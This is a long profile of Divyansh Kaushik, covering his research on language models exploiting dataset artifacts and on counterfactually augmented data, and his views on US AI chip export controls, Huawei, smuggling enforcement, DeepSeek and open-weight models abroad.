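# Divyansh Kaushik on AI chips, export controls, China and open-source AI

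## His career and his research on what language models really learn

Divyansh Kaushik is a computer scientist who became a national-security adviser in Washington. At Carnegie Mellon University, he studied whether language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, solve a task or merely exploit quirks in the data used to test them. Since 2022 he has worked on policy issues including AI chips, technological competition with China, the immigration of scientists, research security and federal standards for AI.

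An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Timura and Toussaint (2026) note in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS has about 500 staff to cover everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement and technical standards, including those for AI.

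### From Carnegie Mellon to Beacon

Kaushik earned a master's degree in 2019 and a doctorate in 2022 from Carnegie Mellon University, according to its alumni profile *Divyansh Kaushik*. He then joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, as a fellow, and in 2023 became its associate director for emerging technologies and national security. The FAS page *Divyansh Kaushik* lists twelve publications from 2022 and 2023, many on visas and federal AI programmes. He was also a non-resident senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, which was his affiliation when he testified to the Senate.

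In June 2024, Beacon Global Strategies (2024), a Washington advisory firm, announced that he had joined its global technology practice as a vice president. His biography was still on the firm's staff page, *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, in September 2026. FAS now describes him as a former senior fellow.

Beacon sells advice to technology companies, which is relevant when weighing Kaushik's views on chips. The Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation, which gave him a scholarship for his master's degree, says in its *Divyansh Kaushik* profile that he advises technology companies and startups on national-security issues in AI and semiconductors. Beacon was already advertising an expanded export control service in October 2024 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2024). On 13 January 2026 it opened a separate practice for export controls and industrial strategy, and hired Kevin Kurland, who had spent nearly three decades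 at BIS, as senior adviser (Beacon Global Strategies, 2026). Meghan Harris, not Kaushik, leads the practice, and Beacon Global Strategies' *Practice Areas* page lists semiconductors among the sectors it serves. The announcements name no clients. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a chip seller would profit from looser rules, while a firm that sells advice on the rules has work for as long as they stay complicated.

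Kaushik credits the doctorate with making him a better judge of other people's claims. He told Carnegie Mellon University that when somebody touts a new technology, he better understands why they say what they do: "I'm able to parse out signals from noise and provide technical insights." His main papers fit that description, as they examine what produced impressive test scores. ACMI Lab, his former research group, lists eight of his papers from 2018 to 2022, and the three most relevant here form a single line of work.

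### Reading tests that did not need much reading

In 2018 researchers measured reading comprehension with large collections of passages, questions and answers. A system that picked the right answer seemed to have used both the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* by removing the information in one or the other. To hide the question, they assigned questions to examples at random and kept each passage with its answer. To hide the passage, they randomised the passages instead. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the text, they replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers. They then trained existing systems on the altered data and compared the scores.

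| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The bAbI benchmark consists of 20 artificial tasks generated from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. On 14 of the 20, a model that never saw the real question got at least half of the answers right. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for the word missing from the 21st. For verbs and prepositions, one of the systems did slightly better without the story. Cutting the story to its last sentence also made little difference for most types of word, though accuracy on common nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%.

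In Who-did-What, a model reads one news article and fills in a person's name missing from another. There are 3.5 candidates on average, so guessing would succeed less than a third of the time, and the passage alone gave 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN benchmark, whose makers had replaced all names with anonymous markers, held up much better. So did SQuAD, where the model has to select a stretch of the passage as its answer. (F1 measures the overlap between the chosen words and the correct ones.)

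If a model can score high on a benchmark with only half of the input, a high score on the whole input cannot prove reading, but this does not show that a model given both halves ignores one of them. Some of the most striking results also partly reflect weak systems. On bAbI task 3, the passage-only model beat the full one by 60% to 39%, probably as much because the full model was badly fitted as because the task was easy. Kaushik and Lipton's advice that every new dataset should come with question-only and passage-only scores still holds despite these reservations. They worried that conferences rewarded researchers for leaving out such unflattering numbers. Siebel Scholars' *Divyansh Kaushik* profile lists a Best Paper award from the 2018 conference where the paper appeared.

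### Teaching by edited copies

The 2018 paper identified problems with tests. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) turned to training in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They studied spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with why the label is right. For example, seagulls in photographs tend to stand on beaches, but the beach doesn't make a bird a seagull. Ordinary statistics cannot separate spurious patterns from relevant ones, because both predict the label. The 2019 paper borrowed a criterion from the study of causes, by which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label.

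Counterfactually augmented data applies that criterion by pairing training examples with copies that people have edited just enough to change the correct label. For example, one reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, but kept the words "sports movie". Because "sports" appears once with each label, a classifier trained on both versions can learn nothing about the verdict from that word.

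The same counting applies across a whole dataset. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 reviews contain the word and 70 of them are negative. The editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 but keep the word "horror", which adds 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. The word now appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer helps predict a review's sentiment.

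Kaushik and his co-authors hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to edit about 2,400 film reviews and several thousand sentence pairs for a total of $10,778. Two workers edited each review, and their choices overlapped by only about a quarter, and by less for long reviews, so there are evidently many ways to flip a review's verdict.

A support vector machine, a simple classifier that here worked from word counts, scored 80.0% on original reviews after training on 1,700 of them, but only 51.0% on the edited versions, which is about chance. Trained on originals and edits together, 3,400 texts in all, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits. Training on 3,400 original reviews alone gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so including the edits lowered accuracy on original reviews only slightly. BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large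 body of text, showed a much smaller gap even when trained only on originals, scoring 87.4% on originals and 82.2% on edits. Training on the edits also helped BERT with text that nobody had edited, which is a more telling test. BERT trained on originals and edits scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and 89.4% on Yelp, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on equally many original reviews.

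Natural language inference, the other task, asks whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. If students are inside a lecture hall, it follows that they are indoors; put them on the soccer field and there is a contradiction. Earlier researchers had noticed that a model could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had fallen into habits. Editors therefore revised premises under a fixed hypothesis, and hypotheses under a fixed premise, to produce each of the other two labels. BERT's accuracy then looked like this:

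| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

A model trained on sixty times as much ordinary data scored ten points lower on revised premises than one trained on the mixed set. The systems behind all these scores are long out of use, and the scores don't indicate how a current model would do. They do show how poorly a score of 90% could reflect the ability people thought it measured.

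### Why the edits should help

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a model simple enough to solve by hand. A hidden common cause z drives two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the label y, which equals a·x₁ plus noise. For example, x₁ could represent words of praise or blame, and x₂ could represent genre. When both features are measured perfectly, least-squares regression correctly gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero.

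Now let the regression see x₁ only through a measurement error with variance s. In the simplest case of their formula, where z affects both features with strength 1 and all the other feature variances are 1 as well, the weights become:

- on x₁, the real cause: 3a / (3 + 2s)
- on x₂, the spurious feature: a·s / (3 + 2s)

At s = 1 these weights are 0.6a and 0.2a, so the weight on genre is already a third of the weight on the words that matter. As s grows without limit, the weight on the real cause falls to zero and the weight on the spurious one approaches a/2. Kaushik and his co-authors argue that a network with limited training data captures meaning imperfectly, much as if x₁ were measured with such an error. An editor who flips the label sets x₁ by hand, which removes the link between the label and x₂.

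They tested a prediction that follows from this. If the edited words correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words during training should do the most harm on unfamiliar kinds of text, while replacing the unedited words should do less harm there, or even help. The support vector machine's results matched the prediction. Replacing the edited words lowered its score by 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp, while replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's results supported only the weaker prediction, that replacing the unedited words would do less harm. On Yelp, doing so lowered its score by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 for the edited words. Words picked out automatically, using the model's attention or gradients, did not show the pattern.

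The same paper also tested whether people had to do the editing. Four programs that rewrote positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive produced worse training data than the human editors on all three outside collections of text. Kaushik and his co-authors thought this hinted at the value of human feedback, and called their causal analysis speculative.

### The critics, and what machines changed

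Most of the inference gains in the 2019 paper came on test pairs made by the same editors as the training pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, or on the 1,700 originals the editors had started from. They then tested it on MNLI, a collection that draws on ten other sources of text. Training on the augmented pairs gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

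On one test, the model trained on the augmented set did worse than either of the others. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the meaning unchanged but introduces a word that models associate with contradiction. Huang and his co-authors suspected that the editors had strengthened this association, because they often flip a sentence by negating it. The augmented set also contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one, because an edited copy repeats most of its original. They concluded that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to buy edits for training, though they still saw value in using them for tests.

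Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained the failure with nearly the same mathematics that Kaushik had used to explain the success. For example, the premise might be that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction, though changing "two" to "three" would have worked just as well. Because "two" appears in both the original and the edited version, as "horror" did in both kinds of review, the model can't distinguish this real but unedited cue from a spurious one and learns to disregard it.

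In their linear model, edits that cover only part of the real signal make the classifier worse than no edits would, unless the edited part makes up more than about 77% of the signal (by squared length). Experiments on the 2019 inference data supported this for narrow kinds of edit. A model trained on pairs where editors had only inserted words scored 79.3% on more insertions but 55.0% on negations, compared with 69.3% on negations for a model trained on ordinary data. Broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, transferred better, and a wider mix of edit types raised accuracy on MNLI.

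The critics have the stronger case on inference. Their objection is weaker for film reviews, probably because changing one word can flip an inference pair, while an editor turning a hostile review into a friendly one has to find nearly every hostile phrase. The edits therefore cover most of the wording that actually conveys sentiment. Independent results are consistent with this explanation. *CREST* (2023), which describes a system for generating edited texts, reports that using the human-edited film reviews improved accuracy on every outside dataset.

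Later research gives less support to the claim that people must do the editing. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on machine-written edits worked better than training on Kaushik's crowdsourced ones in most tests on outside text, though human edits still worked better for human-edited tests. In the CREST experiments, a few good synthetic edits, equal to 4% of the film-review dataset, helped more than the manual ones, but adding synthetic edits for 85% of the dataset began to lower accuracy on outside text.

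Language models now do most of this writing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a program first finds the two-word phrases that most strongly predict a label, and a language model then rewrites premises until each phrase appears with conflicting labels. This addresses part of Joshi and He's complaint, because the researchers choose which correlations to break instead of leaving that to the habits of hired editors. Human edits still serve as a benchmark, and *iFlip* (2026) compares training on its machine-written examples with training on human-written ones.

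It is less clear how much any of this adds to a modern model. In *Macro*'s (2026) experiments, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) had already produced most of the available improvement. Macro's own edits raised accuracy slightly on both datasets, while a rival method's edits lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. *COFFEQA* (2026) cites the Kaushik paper among the work behind a widely studied technique, but notes that few researchers have used the technique to fine-tune large language models.

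The idea has also spread to reward modelling, a part of AI training that barely existed in its present form in 2019. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones, but it can also learn to rely on spurious features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen an answer in one relevant respect while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Because this rewriting can accidentally change irrelevant features, the method adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

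## Chip export controls and their enforcement

Kaushik wants the United States to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and he objects when Washington bargains the restrictions away. He made both points in July 2025 at Hudson Institute's Washington event *Countering Communist Cyborgs*. That week the Trump administration had said it would let Nvidia sell China the H20, a slowed-down chip designed to comply with US rules, in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. "There's a reason why we export controlled it," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*. He said the aim was to deny China both the best models and the means of spreading their use: "We want to deny them an ecosystem."

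White House adviser David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had defended the sale by arguing that the H20 was not state of the art and that China might already have chips as good. Kaushik answered that a buyer needs only 2,700 of them to reach "supercomputer performance". The number seems to come from the export rules, which count a system as a supercomputer once it reaches 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision within a set volume. Nvidia rates the H20 at 74 teraflops in its 32-bit format for AI work, so about 2,700 of them would reach 200 petaflops. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that the government relied on the same supercomputer restrictions when it stopped H20 exports that April. But this is a legal threshold, and leading labs train on far larger clusters, so the figure is more useful for explaining why the H20 fell under the rules than for judging how much a sale would help China.

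Kaushik also worried that imposing controls and then withdrawing them in trade talks "undermines our credibility" with allies. The United States had spent years urging the Dutch and Japanese governments to curb exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and had asked them to match its own controls for the sake of national security. He feared they would expect Washington to sell to China as soon as it was offered a better deal.

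He had discussed chips at more length in a June 2025 interview. TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025) is an automated summary of that interview, so it is more reliable for the gist of his views than for his wording. According to the summary, he did not think the United States could freeze Chinese AI, since no country had managed that in a technology race. He wanted the United States to arrive first and keep a compounding lead by both restricting China and promoting American technology abroad.

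### The diffusion rule and the Gulf

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped AI chip exports to most of them. All but 18 countries faced some restriction, according to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. China remained shut out, while the middle tier included most of the world, including partners such as India, Israel and Poland. A buyer in that tier could order up to about 1,700 chips without counting toward the national cap. The rule also applied US export controls to the parameters of advanced models trained on US-controlled chips, unless the developer published them.

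The TBPN Digest summary lists three aims for the rule: to stop smuggling to China, stop AI development from moving offshore to the Gulf, and restrict remote access, meaning the use of AI chips in another country's data centre over the internet. A ban on sales to China does little to achieve any of these aims, because the chips are first sold legally to buyers outside China, but a worldwide cap at least limits how many chips can be diverted.

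The rule burdened countries that had done nothing wrong. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that middle-tier countries would slowly drift away from US technology, and that the exception for published models would push them towards open-source AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted to keep the tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better, do more against smuggling and use chips as leverage. The Trump administration instead announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the entire rule, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy*.

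Negotiated deals took its place, starting in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were to get advanced chips in exchange for security promises and matching investment in the United States. Kaushik's model for such deals was Microsoft's April 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in the Emirates. The American and Emirati governments backed it with an agreement that required G42 to phase out Chinese hardware by a deadline and to restrict access by military and intelligence bodies. In June 2025 the new deals were much vaguer. It was unclear whether the security terms would bind companies or governments, and whether a Gulf data centre could run Huawei equipment next to American chips.

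The Middle East Institute (2026) supports such deals, arguing that Gulf data centres running on US chips, cloud platforms and security protocols would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa, and leave less room for Chinese ones. This is close to what Kaushik hopes for American technology abroad, and it depends on the sort of terms he found missing. The region has since become dangerous for data centres. The Next Web reported that drones had struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates early in the 2026 war, and that investors had paused some decisions on new ones.

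### From the H20 to the H200

The US government banned direct sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and by August Nvidia and other firms had agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales (World Economic Forum, 2025). In December the administration offered China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which is a throttled version of it.

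BIS turned that offer into a rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, provided the chip is on sale in the United States and meets performance limits, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the conditions listed by Mayer Brown (2026), an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's capabilities, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. The total processing power the exporter ships to China and Macau must also stay below half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States.

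This last condition limits China's share of the chips but not the total number it can receive. If a company ships a million units of a chip to American customers, it may send just under half a million to China, and if American sales double, so does the Chinese allowance. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the US government has never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure success.

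Kaushik's warning about allies has held up reasonably well. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says it has unsettled industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Cromer's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits* (2026) says India has begun to hedge against relying on American technology. Still, these effects are milder than what Kaushik feared, that the Dutch or Japanese government would refuse a US request to match an export control.

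### The case for selling

Most of Kaushik's opponents do not want to arm the Chinese military. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The argument is that sales in China help pay for the expensive design of the next generation of chips, and that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to leave, which gives Washington leverage over them later. It holds that a ban gives up both the revenue and the leverage, and gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls have already sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI ecosystems. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's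 *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*, Nvidia claimed that the controls "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership".

The dependence argument holds only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent, and Beijing seems reluctant. CNAS (2025) argues that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia well before the United States restricted anything, and that lock-in doesn't work on a government with a decades-old policy of replacing foreign suppliers. China's handling of the H200 offer also suggests reluctance, since regulators discussed making buyers apply for approval and explain why no domestic chip would do (Trivium China, 2025). ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate among Chinese commentators. One camp wants the chips because China would otherwise fall well behind, and the other fears slipping back into dependence. The second camp's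 best example is the H20, which Washington allowed, banned and allowed again. These reversals, which Kaushik criticised for their effect on allies, probably also weakened the case for selling, because a customer who expects to be cut off has good reason to build a substitute.

A more careful case for selling chips depends on how fast AI advances. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that looser controls may make sense if AI progress levels off. If progress instead accelerates towards systems far beyond human ability, a temporary lead in computing power could become permanent, and tight controls make more sense. Levelling off now looks less likely than it did. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, judges that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be close to doing so.

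Other critics doubt that chip controls can achieve their aim at all. Chatham House expects controls alone largely to fail, and not only because of smuggling. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in March 2025 that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. Kaushik would probably agree, given what he said about freezing Chinese AI. He and the people who want to sell disagree about whether a delay is worth the downsides, which depends a good deal on Huawei.

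### How far behind Huawei is

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The TBPN Digest summary gives several figures for them, though it does not make clear which are Kaushik's own. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced about 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in violation of US controls. Those were enough for 900,000 to 1 million finished chips. The summary calls these chips the Ascend 910B, but the numbers fit the later 910C better, because each 910C joins two dies. If none failed, 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs, so the estimate implies a loss of about a third in assembly.

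The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Either number makes this one of the largest known failures of the controls. The stockpile also makes Huawei's early output a poor measure of what Chinese factories can do without TSMC.

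The summary puts domestic yields, the share of dies that work, at roughly 20%. *Chips and Consequences*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, cites analysts who put the share below 50%, compared with 90% or more at leading firms. That is consistent with 20% but also with 40%, and the difference affects cost. A factory has to process five dies to get one that works at a 20% yield, two and a half at 40%, and just over one at 90%. Yields may no longer be the tightest limit on production. By September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had identified high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, as the bottleneck.

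The claimed seven-year lag refers to the technology in Huawei's latest server, which makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. With enough electricity and money, a Chinese lab can close part of the gap this way, so it need not be seven years behind in what it can train. Kaushik traced the weakness to the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and estimated that the ban had set Chinese chipmaking back seven to ten years. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, likewise argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up, and dismisses the claim by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang that China is "nanoseconds behind". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded confident in February 2025, when he told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors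 by 2028. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* still places TSMC far ahead, but notes that Beijing is funding several ways around the lithography ban.

If Kaushik is right about Huawei, two of his opponents' arguments are weaker. China would not already have plenty of chips as good as Nvidia's, so each Nvidia chip it bought would add something it could not easily make. Huawei would also be unable to quickly take over the foreign markets that American firms are told to stay out of. In 2025 a Malaysian minister announced an Ascend data centre and then retracted the announcement. The project involved only 3,000 chips, which Kaushik called inconsequential. He expected demand inside China to absorb most of the stockpile. Both points would weaken if Huawei's output grew a lot, as Ren has promised.

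### Smuggling and the agency that polices it

Officials in the same administration have described chip smuggling very differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in mid-2025 that it "gets more airtime than it should" (Combs 2025). In February 2026, David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on." Lokmat Times reported that he called stopping it his office's priority.

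Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled into China, but the known cases are large. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites reporting on at least eight Chinese networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced a case against three people accused of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server, so the true number may be several times higher.

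CSIS put BIS's budget at just under $200 million, so the eight networks alone moved at least four times as much money as the agency spends in a year on all the products and countries it covers. In March 2025 the White House blocked about $20 million of BIS's funds, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). The administration also proposed an increase of $122 million, which Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* welcomed. More money would not immediately replace lost experience, though. Timura and Toussaint describe a series of longtime officials leaving the bureau in the first year of Trump's second term, while the flow of new regulations slowed.

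More funding for BIS is one of the few things both sides agree on. O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, wants Congress to pay for better enforcement of existing rules instead of adding new ones. Many in Congress want both better enforcement and new rules. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are, and a House committee advanced a set of export control bills in April 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, who spoke at the same Hudson event as Kaushik, said the act requires no costly hardware changes and includes no "kill switch". A former BIS enforcement official expected it to produce many false alarms, which would be a serious problem for an agency with so few people to check them.

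### Renting the chips instead

Better enforcement cannot stop legal exports. When the administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, Chinese companies could still buy advanced chips through their units outside China. The Commerce Department closed that gap a year later by stating that such sales need a licence wherever the unit is. No one knows how many chips the companies bought this way in the meantime, but an industry source quoted in CEO Insights India's *US moves to block Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms overseas* guessed hundreds of thousands. If that is even roughly right, the gap mattered far more than the March 2026 smuggling case.

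Chinese labs could also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, which requires no export to a Chinese company. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule covering this remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, which also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The rule adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation named Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and said that they had served as transshipment networks. The administration had thus revived one of the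 diffusion rule's aims eighteen months after that rule ended, with a shorter list of restricted countries.

A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation and held up the listing for months, despite pressure from Bessent. If those reports are accurate, a bigger budget for BIS would not have prevented the delay.

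Whether all this slows China is hard to establish, because nobody can observe the world without controls. Cass, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*, points out that the US share of AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74% since October 2022, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. The controls probably contributed, but American companies also spent enormous sums on data centres in those years and would have gained share anyway. Rhodium Group's projections come closer to isolating the effect of policy. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use:

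| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with remote access through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with H200 licences withdrawn | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These numbers allow a rough test of the claim that controls backfire. If the critics are entirely right, and China's chip output grows slowly when America sells it chips and quickly when it doesn't, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still cost American firms their Chinese revenue, but the US lead in 2027 would be much wider. If the critics are only partly right, the lead in 2030 would be wider too. To the extent that projections can support either side, these favour Kaushik's. But both scenarios assume that the United States closes off smuggling and unregulated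 remote access, and Rhodium Group doubts that Washington will commit fully to either policy. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology figures in the White House to produce something in between, while Beijing continues to build its own chips.

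## Competition with China and open-weight models

Kaushik wants the United States to use the time gained from chip controls to extend its lead and spread its own technology abroad. According to TBPN Digest, he cautiously judged in June 2025 that the country was better placed than a year earlier, provided it did more than deny things to China. The lead will compound if, for instance, the best models attract the customers whose money pays for the next ones, but it will shrink if rivals can catch up cheaply. In January 2025, many investors thought a Chinese company had just shown that this was possible.

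### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

Kaushik had singled out that company, DeepSeek, four months earlier, at a Senate hearing in September 2024. A senator asked how to measure who was ahead in AI, and he answered that no single metric would do. He said American frontier models were "undisputedly in the lead", but DeepSeek's published results were "actually very competitive to our models" (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-404*). CSIS later noted that few people in the West outside the field had heard of DeepSeek at that point. Kaushik also said that it had been a financial firm until the Chinese government told it to work on AI, but he gave no source. He made his other main comments on the company in June 2025, after the first excitement over R1 had passed.

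DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls this the biggest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell far fewer chips if good models didn't need nearly as many.

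The panic began with a training cost of under $6 million for V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1. That figure was calculated by multiplying 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an estimated $2 an hour. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that it covers only the final, successful run, and not the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning or the cost of serving users. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that it also excludes the price of the data centres, the chips and a large technical team. Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution, cite experts who put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars, roughly 90 times as much. DeepSeek was still unusually efficient. It reported using about 2,000 chips for the run, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system.

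R1 also did not show that a lab could manage without advanced American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first US rules of October 2022. Those rules set one threshold for a chip's processing power and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced the data speed and kept the processing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, says the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. With a faster ban, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which the H800 outperforms 6.7 times in computing. V3's final training run works out at about eight weeks on 2,000 H800s. On 2,000 H20s it would have taken about thirteen months, if raw computing power were the only limit.

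That supports Kaushik's view that well-designed controls buy time. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips and that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. This argument has some merit, but DeepSeek published its methods, and American labs with many more chips could use them too. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects the popular comparison with Sputnik partly for this reason. The Soviet satellite owed little to American expertise, whereas Chinese and American developers build on each other's research, open-source tools and hardware. This exchange also makes it harder for a lead to grow, because competitors can use whatever the leader publishes.

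### Paying for American models abroad

Kaushik's proposal for open-weight models starts with price. In the June 2025 interview, he argued that nobody in Kenya will pay $200 a month for a frontier model. That is $2,400 a year, roughly Kenya's GDP per person. Chinese developers let anyone download capable models for free. If American companies offer only expensive subscriptions, people will build their products on Chinese models, and the longer they do so, the harder it will be to switch.

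His main concern is what he calls swing states, countries now under China's influence that could still adopt American technology. He wants American open-weight models in use there before Chinese ones become entrenched, and he wants two federal lenders to pay for it: the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects in developing countries, and the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods and services.

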